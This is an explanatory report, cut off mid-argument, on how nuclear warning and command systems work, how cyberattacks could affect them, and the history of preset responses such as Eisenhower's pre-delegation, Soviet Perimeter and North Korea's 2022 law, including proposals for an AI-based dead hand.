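# Preset and AI-assisted responses to cyberattacks on nuclear early-warning and command systems

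## How nuclear warning and command work, and what a cyberattack can do to them

Nuclear-armed states rely on satellites and radars to warn them of an attack, and on communications networks to carry orders to their weapons. Both depend on computers, so both are open to cyberattack. A military can decide how to respond to a cyberattack during the crisis, or it can prepare a preset response, which is an action decided beforehand and tied to a stated trigger, with some or all of the work left to software. The software might be an alarm with a fixed threshold, or an AI system that weighs the evidence and recommends what to do.

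How far a military should rely on preset or AI-assisted responses depends on the systems involved. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures, sensors, networks and command posts through which leaders learn of an attack and direct nuclear forces. The American version is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Nobody designed them as a whole. According to Cortino and Murphy's *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026), American NC3 began in the 1950s with a line of Arctic radars watching for Soviet bombers and had its last significant upgrade in the 1980s.

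### One warning, minute by minute

Land-based missiles fired from Russia would take about thirty minutes to reach the United States. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019), a former Minuteman launch officer, reconstructs what would happen in that time.

Within a minute of a missile launch, infrared sensors on satellites detect the hot exhaust. The data go immediately to the Pentagon's war room, to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and to Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces from Nebraska. By the fourth minute, the warning crews must report no, medium or high confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile threat. If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president before the ninth minute and connect whichever advisers they can reach. The STRATCOM commander then has about a minute to describe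 the threat, explain the options for striking back and the civilian deaths each would likely cause, and recommend an option.

The ground radars detect the missiles only after this. US practice calls for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, on the reasoning that a fault in one is unlikely to show up in the other. Blair puts radar detection between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (2019), by Harvey, a former senior Pentagon official for nuclear programmes, puts it between the tenth and twentieth. On either estimate, the president's conference opens on satellite data alone. This is hard to reconcile with *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), which states that the US system triggers an alert only when two independent sensors have detected the threat.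 That statement may describe the standard for a confirmed attack and not for the first call.

In Blair's timeline, the president deliberates from about the tenth minute to the seventeenth. The president alone decides whether to launch. The president can ask military advisers for counsel, but they must then transmit and carry out an order to launch (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In Blair's account, the advisers on the call mostly listen unless the president asks their views, and in exercises and real events some have failed to join in time.

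At minute 17 the president tells the war room which option to execute, and the officers there demand a code that proves the speaker's identity. By minute 20 they have sent the order, which is about half the length of a tweet. It contains the chosen option, the launch time, the codes that unlock the weapons, and codes that the crews check against ones they already hold to confirm the order is genuine. (In the older Minuteman II system, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, the order came over a loudspeaker, and the crew verified it before unlocking a small red safe.) By minute 22 the crews have sent their launch signals, and the missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes. Russian warheads begin to land between minutes 27 and 30. American submarines start firing at about minute 35, and bombers based in the United States release their weapons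 eight to twelve hours after the attack began.

Analysts disagree about how much of this time the president would have to think. Blair's schedule allows about seven minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best. Much of the difference may depend on whether the president waits for radar confirmation. By Blair's figures, that confirmation comes at the fifteenth minute and leaves two minutes to decide, though it could come after the deadline on Harvey's wider range.

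Submarines can fire missiles from much closer, which leaves less time to respond. On Blair's schedule the launch order goes out in the eighteenth minute at the earliest, so any missile with a shorter flight would land first unless everyone involved moved faster. Harvey's worst case was a low-flying cruise missile fired at Washington from a quiet Russian submarine near the east coast, followed immediately by an attack on the missile silos. There might be no warning, and he conceded that the United States never adequately solved the problem. Blair thought such missiles would probably escape detection for their whole flight. An attack of this kind, which kills leaders or cuts them off from their forces so that they cannot order retaliation, is called decapitation. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, ranked an attack on the national leadership as the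 most worrying threat to decision time.

Saltini and colleagues describe the Russian and American systems as vast Cold War networks, each linking hundreds of sites under a single decision-maker. China's system is much simpler. It has little old hardware to refit, so they think China can adopt current technology faster.

### Always and never

Military planners require nuclear command systems to ensure that weapons always work when the president properly orders their use and never work otherwise, whether through accident, theft or a false order. Measures that serve one of these demands tend to harm the other, which is known as the always/never problem. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, weapons that stand ready at a moment's notice, or that fire automatically, are more likely to go off inadvertently. Weapons behind many safeguards are more likely to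 be lost in a crisis before anyone can use them.

The United States tries to satisfy both demands with duplication and checks. Harvey lists two physically separate communications links to the forces, screening of the people who handle the weapons, and a rule that nobody works on a warhead alone. People still make mistakes, and Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM relayed a practice launch order as though it were real.

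Blair's timeline is short mostly because of one procedure, launch under attack, which means launching nuclear weapons after warning of incoming missiles but before those missiles land. Missiles in silos cannot move, and an enemy knows where they are, so the president must either fire them within the half hour or risk losing them. In a 1968 history, Strategic Air Command favoured firing on warning because Soviet submarine missiles might hit the silos first (National Security Archive, 2019). The option entered the US nuclear war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

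Defenders of launch under attack, including War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, argue that it keeps the silo force survivable and discourages planning for a first strike against it. Harvey accepts the deterrent logic but points out that a president can also decline to use the option. Submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate later, and each silo missile now carries one warhead instead of three or ten, which makes it a less valuable target. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launch under attack but to keep the capability. As long as it remains, a president may have to act on what the sensors report in the first 15 minutes, before anyone can inspect the damage. Anyone who can tamper with those reports, or with the lines that carry them, can influence the decision.

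### Four effects of a cyberattack

Harvey's two main fears about intrusion are that an attacker could stop an authorised response to a real strike, or could cause a launch when no strike had occurred. These match the two halves of the always/never problem. Sorting attacks by what they do to the victim helps in deciding how to respond.

In some cyberattacks, the intruder only copies information, and the warning and command systems keep working. States do this to one another in peacetime, and Harvey lists it first among the steps by which a conflict might grow into a large nuclear strike. The danger is that defenders who find foreign code in a command network may be unable to tell whether the intruder meant to spy or to disable the network. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, warn that if officials found such code during a conflict and judged that it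 could disable strategic forces, the risk of nuclear use could rise.

Loss of service is easier to recognise. A sensor stops reporting, the president's conference drops out, or an order never reaches the crews. In 2010, an accidental computer hardware failure took fifty nuclear missiles in Wyoming offline for nearly an hour, which gives some idea of the scale. Harvey adds that an attacker could also block the message that tells forces to stop fighting. The victim has to guess at the attacker's motive, because many of these satellites and networks also carry conventional military traffic, which may have been the target.

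False data could make early-warning computers report a launch that never happened, miss a real one, or misjudge its size. An attacker might also alter orders before they reach the crews. Faulty parts have caused false warnings without a cyberattack, and Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer see a high risk of a mistaken nuclear response if a convincing fake warning reached leaders who had weapons ready to fire within minutes. The rule about two kinds of sensor protects against fake warnings because an attacker would have to deceive satellites and radars consistently. It protects least in the first ten minutes, before the radars can detect any missiles.

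The last effect, loss of trust in true data, can occur without any tampering. The sensors work and the reports are correct, but the people reading them know or suspect that someone has been inside the network. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, warned that a successful attack could make commanders lose trust in their information and in their ability to control their own forces. A president might then dismiss a genuine warning, or take a screen showing no missiles as proof that the enemy had blinded the sensors before striking. Technicians can settle such doubts if they have days, but they would have only minutes during a missile attack.

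It is unclear how likely any of this is. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer found no publicly disclosed cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system as of September 2018, and they base their case on accidents, official studies and reasoning about what digital equipment allows. Harvey thought existing safeguards offered ways to counter such attacks, but he also reported that opinions about the system's resilience ranged from "We're OK!" to "We don't really know!". Congress now requires a yearly assessment of how well NC3 would withstand cyberattacks.

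### Automation and AI in the system today

People use "AI" for three different kinds of software, so claims about AI in NC3 are hard to compare without knowing which kind each speaker means.

Fixed-rule software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. If a heat signature or a flight path crosses a set threshold, the alarm goes off. The same input always gives the same output, and engineers can trace how the software produced it. In machine learning, engineers supply examples and the program extracts patterns from them. It can pick out faint or complicated signals that a simple threshold would miss, but engineers have a harder time tracing how it reached a result, and it often needs retraining when conditions change. It also needs good examples, and nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack. Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, are machine-learning systems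 trained on vast amounts of text. They can summarise intelligence reports or draft a list of options, but they can also produce a fluent answer that is wrong.

Fixed-rule software has been part of nuclear warning for decades. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that early-warning systems use it to identify a missile's launch and trajectory, then pass the result to human operators to validate. Saltini and colleagues write that software in the American system also tracks the readiness of the forces, lays out options for leaders, and composes the launch message once a person has made the decision. In November 2026, Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* still described existing early warning as semi-automated and treated better AI processing of its data as a future possibility.

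The evidence on newer kinds of AI is thinner and partly contradictory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of thirty specialists, reports that the United States uses rule-based AI in several parts of its nuclear forces and is probably exploring machine learning. It was unclear whether the country was considering language models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. He can hardly have meant rule-based AI, which is already there. His statement looks too strong even for machine learning, because earlier that year STRATCOM's commander, General Anthony Cotton, had told Congress of opportunities to adopt it in the nuclear systems architecture.

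Officers have been fairly open about how they would like to use AI. At a March 2025 conference covered in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), one general wanted AI to find the fastest and safest path for an order through a network that an enemy had partly compromised. A Space Force colonel suggested using it to predict when equipment would need maintenance. Cotton had earlier spoken of getting options to a president in minutes instead of hours. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that by June 2026 the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though they named NC3 cybersecurity as one area where nuclear work continued.

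AI seems to be used more in the systems around NC3 than in NC3 itself. NORAD's Pathfinder program combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a sharply critical article, reports that the military is increasingly building AI into systems that predict when an adversary is about to launch. Shanahan worried that AI output from ordinary intelligence systems would shape a nuclear decision without the decision-makers knowing AI was involved.

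Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that significant parts of NC3 are classified and that they had to piece together their account from open sources. They call it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated, partly because OpenAI has an agreement with the three US nuclear weapons laboratories to let researchers test its models there. The agreement is weak evidence, since those laboratories do research on weapons and do not run the warning network. Outsiders cannot tell whether a machine-learning model now contributes to the confidence level that warning crews report in the fourth minute, and they know even less about Russia and China.

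Software's authority to act without permission matters as much as its type. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself and a person can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part. One system can contain all three arrangements. The president's launch order has a human in the loop, in line with official US policy. A network that rerouted messages by itself while an operator watched would have a human on the loop. An alarm that sounds at a preset threshold leaves humans out of the loop at that step, although people assess the warning afterwards. The officials in TWZ's report said that humans must be in the loop, or at least on it. The two differ most when the person hesitates or cannot be reached, because the action then goes ahead with a human on the loop but not with a human in it.

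## What a preset response is, and which ones states have adopted

Militaries write a great many plans for crises, and most of those plans bind nobody. A preset response does bind, because the action follows from its trigger without a fresh decision at the top. Five parts are enough to describe such a response and to compare it with others:

1. The trigger is the observed condition that sets the response going, such as the loss of all contact with the president.
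2. The standard of evidence is how sure someone must be that the condition holds, and which checks they must make first.
3. The action can be anything from moving an aircraft to firing every missile in the force.
4. The executor is the person or machine that carries the action out.
5. The stop is the means of calling the action off after the trigger has occurred, including who can use it and until when.

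An air force might, for example, order the crews of its flying command posts to take off whenever the satellite warning feed fails for ten minutes and nobody at the ground station answers the telephone. The failed feed is the trigger, the ten-minute wait and the unanswered call are the standard of evidence, and a radioed recall is the stop. If a software fault caused the failure, the air force has only wasted some fuel. If the response were a missile launch instead of a take-off, much more would depend on the other four parts. One cyberattack can also affect several parts at once. An intruder who cuts a commander's communication lines may set off the trigger and also block the channel that would have carried the recall.

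A planned response without a binding trigger is only a contingency plan. The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) was the American plan for nuclear war from 1960. By late 1962 it offered a president two pre-emptive options and three retaliatory ones, according to a National Security Archive document collection (2018). Planners had chosen the targets and weapons long beforehand, but a president could pick any of the five options or none. Launch under attack works the same way today, since it happens only if the president orders it.

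Pre-delegation does have a binding trigger. A leader authorizes a subordinate in advance to act under stated conditions without a fresh order, and the subordinate judges whether those conditions hold. The practice is far older than nuclear weapons. Feaver and Geers note in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that naval captains used to sail beyond the reach of any messenger with written orders for the situations their governments could foresee. They distinguish pre-delegation from two other ways of coping with a dead or missing president. Under succession, the whole office passes down a legal list, from the vice president to the speaker of the House and eventually to the cabinet. Under devolution, command of the forces passes to the defense secretary and then down the military ranks, which could produce several acting presidents at once if communications failed,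 returned and failed again. Under pre-delegation, the president keeps the office and delegates a single power for specified circumstances.

In an automated response, a machine carries out the action and no human decides at the time. In an AI-assisted response, an AI system does some of the judging or preparation, such as estimating whether an attack is under way, recommending an action, or preparing one for a person to approve. These categories overlap. An AI system could weigh the evidence for an officer who holds pre-delegated authority. It could also assist with a response that nobody had preset, by drafting options for a president during a crisis. There is no public account of machine learning being used in the preset nuclear responses of the United States, the Soviet Union or North Korea, which rest on written orders and, in the Soviet case, on fixed rules.

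### Eisenhower's instructions

President Eisenhower had to plan for a Soviet surprise attack that might leave American commanders with nuclear weapons but no one to order their use. In the mid-1950s he approved advance instructions for using nuclear air-defence weapons over American territory, and he soon supported broader ones, as Burr (2001) recounts in an edition of the declassified papers. A February 1957 draft ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks and required an immediate report to the president after any use, according to *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020). Eisenhower signed the authorization that May. State Department and Pentagon officials then took until late 1959 to turn it into detailed instructions that he would approve.

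He watched the drafting closely. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that handing the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the text, and each would have to certify that they had shown it to nobody else. Papers published by the National Security Archive show that in December of that year he was again concerned that those commanders should not pass the authority down without his specific approval, for instance to the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe.

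The trigger required both an attack from a short list and a commander with no time or means to get a decision from the president or a successor. The list ranged from a submarine launching missiles at the United States, through major attacks on American forces, to a nuclear attack on the country itself.

The standard of evidence for retaliating after a nuclear attack on the United States is partly public. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs' instructions to the head of Strategic Air Command, sets two conditions. Procedures approved by the president must have authenticated that an attack had occurred, and communication with the Joint Chiefs must be impossible. Censors have removed the words that follow, which presumably grant the authority to strike back.

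The parallel text for the commander in the Atlantic allowed weaker evidence. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, this commander had to identify every possible communication channel beforehand and use all available means to find out whether an attack had happened. If those procedures established that communication was impossible, the commander could assume that the United States had been attacked. That may have been a fair inference in the 1950s, when little short of an attack was likely to cut every link to Washington at once. An intruder in the communications network might now be able to cut those links while Washington is intact. Much of the surrounding text is still secret, and it may have required further checks before the commander could fire anything.

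The permitted action depended on the kind of attack. President Johnson renewed the arrangements in the spring of 1964 with few changes, and that September his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, summarised them for him in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Bundy described four cases. Commanders could use nuclear weapons in the air against an incoming air or space attack, and at sea against an imminent missile attack from the sea, without contacting the president if the delay would make it impossible to prevent the attack. In the other two cases, they had to make every effort to reach the president first. If the Soviet Union attacked the United States with nuclear weapons, commanders could reply with a strategic attack on the Soviet Union. If the enemy launched a major assault on American forces at sea or abroad, they could strike the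 hostile forces but not Soviet territory.

Bundy traced the difference to Eisenhower's belief that using a nuclear weapon was much less serious when it would hit only military forces. Commanders had the most freedom where a mistake would kill the fewest civilians. The rule was less strict about what could provoke a nuclear reply. Burr notes that the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas, so the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war if Warsaw Pact tanks had overrun West Germany.

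The executors were the heads of the largest commands, including Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command. Feaver and Geers count up to seven commanders with this authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. The stop was that the authority lapsed as soon as a commander could communicate with the president or a successor. The Atlantic commander also had to tell bomber crews that they might have to turn back before reaching their targets. Missile crews could not recall a missile after launch, so the stop lost much of its value as missiles replaced bombers.

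The public did not know about this. When Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, raised the subject in 1964, Johnson said in a speech in Seattle that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy advised him that the statement was inaccurate and could be called deceptive, but Johnson did not correct it.

### Furtherance and its revision

By March 1964 the instructions were code-named Furtherance. Johnson approved an updated version on 26 March, on the understanding that it was basically what Eisenhower had approved and Kennedy had continued. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, traces what happened to it over the next four years.

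If a surprise attack left the president and any successor out of reach, and officers had confirmed a nuclear detonation on American territory, commanders could launch an all-out attack on the "Sino-Soviet" bloc. In a clarification included in the National Security Archive's 2018 collection, General Andrew Goodpaster, director of the Joint Staff, said this covered every communist country aligned with Moscow or Beijing and spared only Yugoslavia. China would be a target even if it had taken no part in the surprise attack. Bundy's summary that September named only the Soviet Union as the target, so a president relying on it would not have learned that China was included.

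By then the SIOP already allowed a president to hold back strikes on China, because American planners knew that Moscow and Beijing had fallen out, but Furtherance still did not give commanders that option. The president therefore had more choice than the commanders who would act if he were killed, even though they might have understood the situation just as well. This difference lasted until 1968.

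Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford brought the problem to Johnson on 14 October that year. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), Clifford proposed three changes. First, the response could target either country instead of automatically targeting both, and it could be limited, since the attack might be accidental. Second, a conventional attack would receive a conventional response. Third, two documents would replace the existing one, with the second summarizing American nuclear agreements with other countries. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, called the revision essential and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

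It is unclear exactly what triggered the full response before the revision. According to the 2018 collection, a nuclear detonation had to be confirmed first. In Burr's 2012 account, which draws on the notes of the meeting, commanders would have launched everything even after a conventional attack or an accident. According to the notes, the existing plan called for a nuclear reply to a conventional attack, but Burr is unsure which plan Clifford meant. The accounts could be reconciled if the conventional case came from the separate rule about assaults on American forces abroad, for which Bundy's summary mentions no nuclear threshold. Only the full text could settle the question, and the released copy is heavily censored.

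The revision changed what commanders could do more visibly than it changed the standard of evidence for acting. Commanders could now fit the response to the attack, but they also had to work out who had attacked and on what scale, while their superiors were dead or unreachable. The new instructions also provided for "personal authority" to pass to others if the commanders themselves were unavailable, which increased the number of people who might execute the response.

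Feaver and Geers write that the United States reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of these arrangements. Blair, the former launch officer, wrote in 1993 that variants survived until at least the mid-1980s. Both accounts can be true if the government withdrew only some of the authority. Nobody outside government knows whether any of it remains.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built the best-known preset response, Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee retaliation even if an attack destroyed its leadership. Designers began work on it in the 1970s. In the 1960s, according to Podvig (2025), the General Staff relied on the general-purpose military communication system to send launch orders, and a strike on Moscow might well have disabled it.

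*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) gives the most detailed public account of the machinery. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it and checked key details with American officials. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a special radio station near Moscow a message that contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles and allows the station to operate on its own. If the station's instruments then detect both a break in communications with the General Staff and nuclear explosions nearby, its equipment assembles a launch order and sends it through a buried antenna to rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets carry transmitters instead of warheads. They launch themselves and fly over the missile fields for about thirty minutes, broadcasting the launch order directly to the weapons below, so the silo crews don't need to act.

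On 13 November 1984 the Soviet military tested the chain with live missiles. The radio station sent its order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order, and one of those missiles launched toward a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence saw two launches forty minutes apart and at first took them for an ordinary test.

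Accounts disagree on what the people in the bunker were for. Blair describes a small team who carry out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else runs automatically. On that account Perimeter is an automated response once the General Staff has switched it on, with humans out of the loop. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describes a chain of four if-then checks that ends with a human decision:

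- The first check was whether anyone had switched the system on.
- If so, the system looked for signs that a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil.
- If it found them, it tested the links to the General Staff's war room. If the links were working, and somewhere between fifteen minutes and an hour passed with no further signs of attack, the system shut down.
- If the links were dead, it passed authority to launch to whoever was on duty in the bunker.

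On this second account, the fixed rules cover only the trigger and the evidence. The machine then activates a kind of pre-delegated authority held by the duty officers, who could presumably refuse to use it. In Blair's version, a team that only operated the equipment would have had no recognised right to refuse, though its members could still have disobeyed.

Blair's account is closer to the builders, and the test shows that the later links in the chain could work without crews. But the test covered rockets and radios, so it shows little about who would have decided inside the bunker, which is where the accounts differ. The disagreement matters for any claim that a state has already entrusted nuclear retaliation to a machine, and for proposals by a few American analysts to build a US dead hand.

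In both accounts, Perimeter can be triggered only if people have already activated it, communications have broken down, and there are signs of a nuclear explosion. A cyberattack that only cut the General Staff's lines would therefore not have set it off. This is a stricter test than the one in the American instructions to the Atlantic commander, who could infer an attack from silence. Blair likened American pre-delegation to Perimeter, calling it a doomsday machine with "less technical gadgetry", since American commanders could order retaliation on much the same two signs.

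Russia kept Perimeter after the Soviet Union collapsed. Blair wrote in 1993 that the Russians were still spending lavishly to modernise it. Its present condition and its crew's current role are unclear.

### North Korea's law of 2022

On 8 September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law on nuclear policy that includes a preset response. If an attack by hostile forces places the nuclear command and control system "in danger", a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately", as quoted in English in 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022). The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* reports that this was the first time Pyongyang had set out such a provision, and that the strike is to follow an "operation plan decided in advance".

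North Korea's trigger is much looser than Perimeter's. An attack only has to endanger the command system, even if it is not nuclear, kills no one and cuts no communication lines. Read literally, the clause would cover a cyberattack on the networks Kim Jong Un uses to command his forces, including an intrusion his officers found before it did any damage. It is unknown whether North Korean planners read it that way. The clause also contains no standard of evidence and no procedure for calling off the strike, though the secret operation plan may include them.

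The same law also lists wider conditions that allow nuclear use even earlier. One covers nuclear or non-nuclear attacks on the leadership and the nuclear command organisation. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, notes that North Korea claims the right to act when it judges such an attack to be imminent. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* finds five conditions in all, broad enough to cover almost any military or political crisis. These conditions permit Kim to use nuclear weapons, whereas the clause on the command system orders a strike.

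"Automatically" is the hardest word to interpret. 38 North thinks it refers to an order that Kim would record or write in advance and give to commanders when he feared an attack might remove him. Officers would then fire the available weapons from assigned sites at assigned targets. The law supports this reading because it also sets up a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to help him make and carry out the decision. People would carry out the strike, but 38 North doubts that surviving leaders would have any right to reconsider it. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* compares the arrangement to Perimeter, which it describes as launching without human involvement, and expects North Korea to try to build something similar in the long term. That is compatible with 38 North's reading, since such a system need not exist yet.

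If 38 North is right, the strike would be a preset response carried out by people, so it would be closer to pre-delegation than to automation. But Eisenhower's instructions required an American commander to judge whether the conditions held and which enemy was responsible, whereas a North Korean officer with a prepared order may only have to judge whether the order is genuine. 38 North notes that the North Korean arrangement suits only a single burst of retaliation with little thought for what comes next.

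Later changes have made North Korea's position less clear. In September 2023 the parliament wrote the country's nuclear policy into the constitution, as DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023) reported. A further revision was adopted in 2026 and made public by South Korea that May. Article 89 now gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim, and provides that he "may also delegate authority" to the state nuclear command organisation, as translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026).

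The Institute treats Article 89 as North Korea's first mention of nuclear delegation and a possible move towards a less centralised system. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), the article very likely only publicises plans that have existed for years. Under either reading, Kim decides whether to delegate. If he does so before a crisis and attaches conditions, this would be pre-delegation. If he never delegates, Article 89 adds nothing to the 2022 clause.

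Article 89 of the amended constitution does not require the military to retaliate with nuclear weapons if a foreign adversary assassinates Kim. The News International reported that the constitution does require this, and linked the change to the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The reported requirement closely resembles the 2022 clause, which suggests that someone confused the old law with the new article.

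### Threats that leave the decision open

The United States and Russia have also warned in published policy that they could respond with nuclear weapons to an attack on their nuclear command or warning systems. These warnings include something like a trigger but leave almost everything else for the president to decide at the time, so they are not preset responses.

The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a Pentagon statement of nuclear policy, was the most explicit American version. It listed non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons, including attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, and their warning systems. The list made no exception for cyberattacks. The Biden administration's 2022 review dropped the list and kept a general statement that nuclear weapons also deter a narrow range of other high-consequence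 strategic attacks. Under either document, a president who lost a warning satellite could have responded with sanctions, a conventional strike, or no action.

Russia's 2020 decree on nuclear deterrence set out conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One was enemy action against critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt retaliation by the nuclear forces. The Russian word for that action, *vozdeistvie*, is broader than "attack" and could plausibly include a cyberattack. The revised doctrine of November 2024 kept this condition and loosened others. For example, the 2020 text required a conventional attack to threaten the state's existence, while the 2024 text requires a critical threat to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity. Under both versions, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

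A few months before the revision, attacks on Russian radars had raised the question of how the Russian wording would apply. In late May 2024 a drone damaged an early-warning radar station at Armavir in southern Russia, and within days another reportedly attacked a second station near Orsk, more than 1,500 kilometres from Ukraine. Press reports attributed both attacks to Ukrainian military intelligence. Ukraine regarded the radars as part of the Russian war effort. American officials believed they played no part in it, and told Kyiv they were worried Russia might think its nuclear deterrent was under attack. Such disputes are likely wherever states use the same sensors, networks or weapons for nuclear and conventional missions, which is known as entanglement.

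Russia did not reply with nuclear weapons. Under its doctrine, it could argue that its condition for doing so had not been met, since losing one radar reduces the warning of an attack without preventing retaliation, but it could also have argued the opposite. Russian leaders had time to look at the damage and consider who had done it and why. Under a rule like North Korea's, officers might have been required to launch after the same attack. The case is only a partial guide to cyberattacks, because a burnt radar building is visible from space and Russia had little doubt about who had sent the drones.

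### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Standard of evidence | Action | Executor | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's instructions, for retaliation | Nuclear attack on the United States with the president out of reach | Authentication by approved procedures; for the Atlantic commander, failure of all communications could suffice | Nuclear retaliation against the enemy identified as responsible | A few senior commanders | Authority lapses when contact returns; bombers can turn back |
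| Furtherance, 1964 | Surprise attack with the president and successors out of reach | Confirmed nuclear detonation on US soil, though accounts differ on conventional attack | All-out nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies | Senior commanders | Probably as under Eisenhower; text largely secret |
| Furtherance, 1968 | Attack with the president dead or missing | Largely secret, but commanders must tell which country attacked | Response against one country, possibly limited; conventional reply to conventional attack | Senior commanders or their designated replacements | Largely secret |
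| Perimeter | Activation by the General Staff, then nuclear explosions and lost contact | Instruments must register both | Launch order to the surviving missiles | Machines with a small technical team (Blair), or a bunker crew with authority to launch (IEEE Spectrum) | Shutdown if contact with the General Staff holds (IEEE Spectrum) |
| North Korea's 2022 law | Attack that endangers the nuclear command system | None published | Nuclear strike under a plan made in advance | Probably officers with a prepared order from Kim | None published |
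| US reviews, 2018 and 2022 (declared policy) | Attacks on command and warning, named in 2018 only | Left open | Nuclear use is one possibility | Forces acting on the president's order | The president can decline to act |
| Russian doctrine, 2020 and 2024 (declared policy) | Action against sites whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation | Left open | Nuclear use is one possibility | Forces acting on the president's order | The president can decline to act |

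## The argument for deciding the response in advance

The drafters of Eisenhower's instructions and the designers of Perimeter shared a worry: an enemy might strike in a way that left nobody able to order retaliation. The argument for a preset response starts from that worry and has four premises:

1. An attack on a state's warning or command systems could prevent it from retaliating.
2. The attack could take effect faster than the state's leaders can decide what to do.
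3. A preset response would carry out what those leaders would have ordered.
4. The prospect of that response deters an adversary who knows about it.

If all four hold, adversaries have less reason to attack a state that has preset its response. But the response could go off by mistake, so the argument also assumes that no safer measure would protect the state as well.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who designed courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force, made the best-known case for an American system in 2019, in an article republished as Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*. They proposed an AI-based system with "predetermined response decisions" as one of four options. The others were forces that could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, a policy of striking first if intelligence showed an attack was coming, and new missiles near adversaries' borders that would give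 those adversaries equally little time to respond. They wrote that the choice among the options was not their main concern. Five years later, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, they firmly supported the dead hand system.

### Could an attack prevent retaliation?

A cyberattack alone does not destroy missiles. If an intruder disabled the American command network for three hours, the president could not launch under attack until service returned, but the weapons would still be there afterward. To prevent retaliation altogether, the attacker would have to combine the outage with a strike that destroyed the weapons or killed the people authorized to use them.

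Destroying the weapons would be very hard. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) judged that only Russia had enough warheads to contemplate disarming the United States. Even Russia would almost certainly fail unless it became dramatically better at tracking submarines. The silos are also less vulnerable than planners once feared. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) cite Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulations in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survive a first strike.

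The command system is the weaker point, since surviving weapons are useless without an order. Winnefeld (2019), a former NORAD commander and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* that if an attack killed the president before any order went out, it would be very difficult to get a usable decision from a successor. Lowther and McGiffin feared that both the peacetime network and the hardened backup meant to outlast an attack might fail before a president could respond. For the United States, then, the first premise is plausible for command but much less so for weapons. It is more plausible on both counts for a state with few missiles and no submarines at sea.

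### Would leaders have time?

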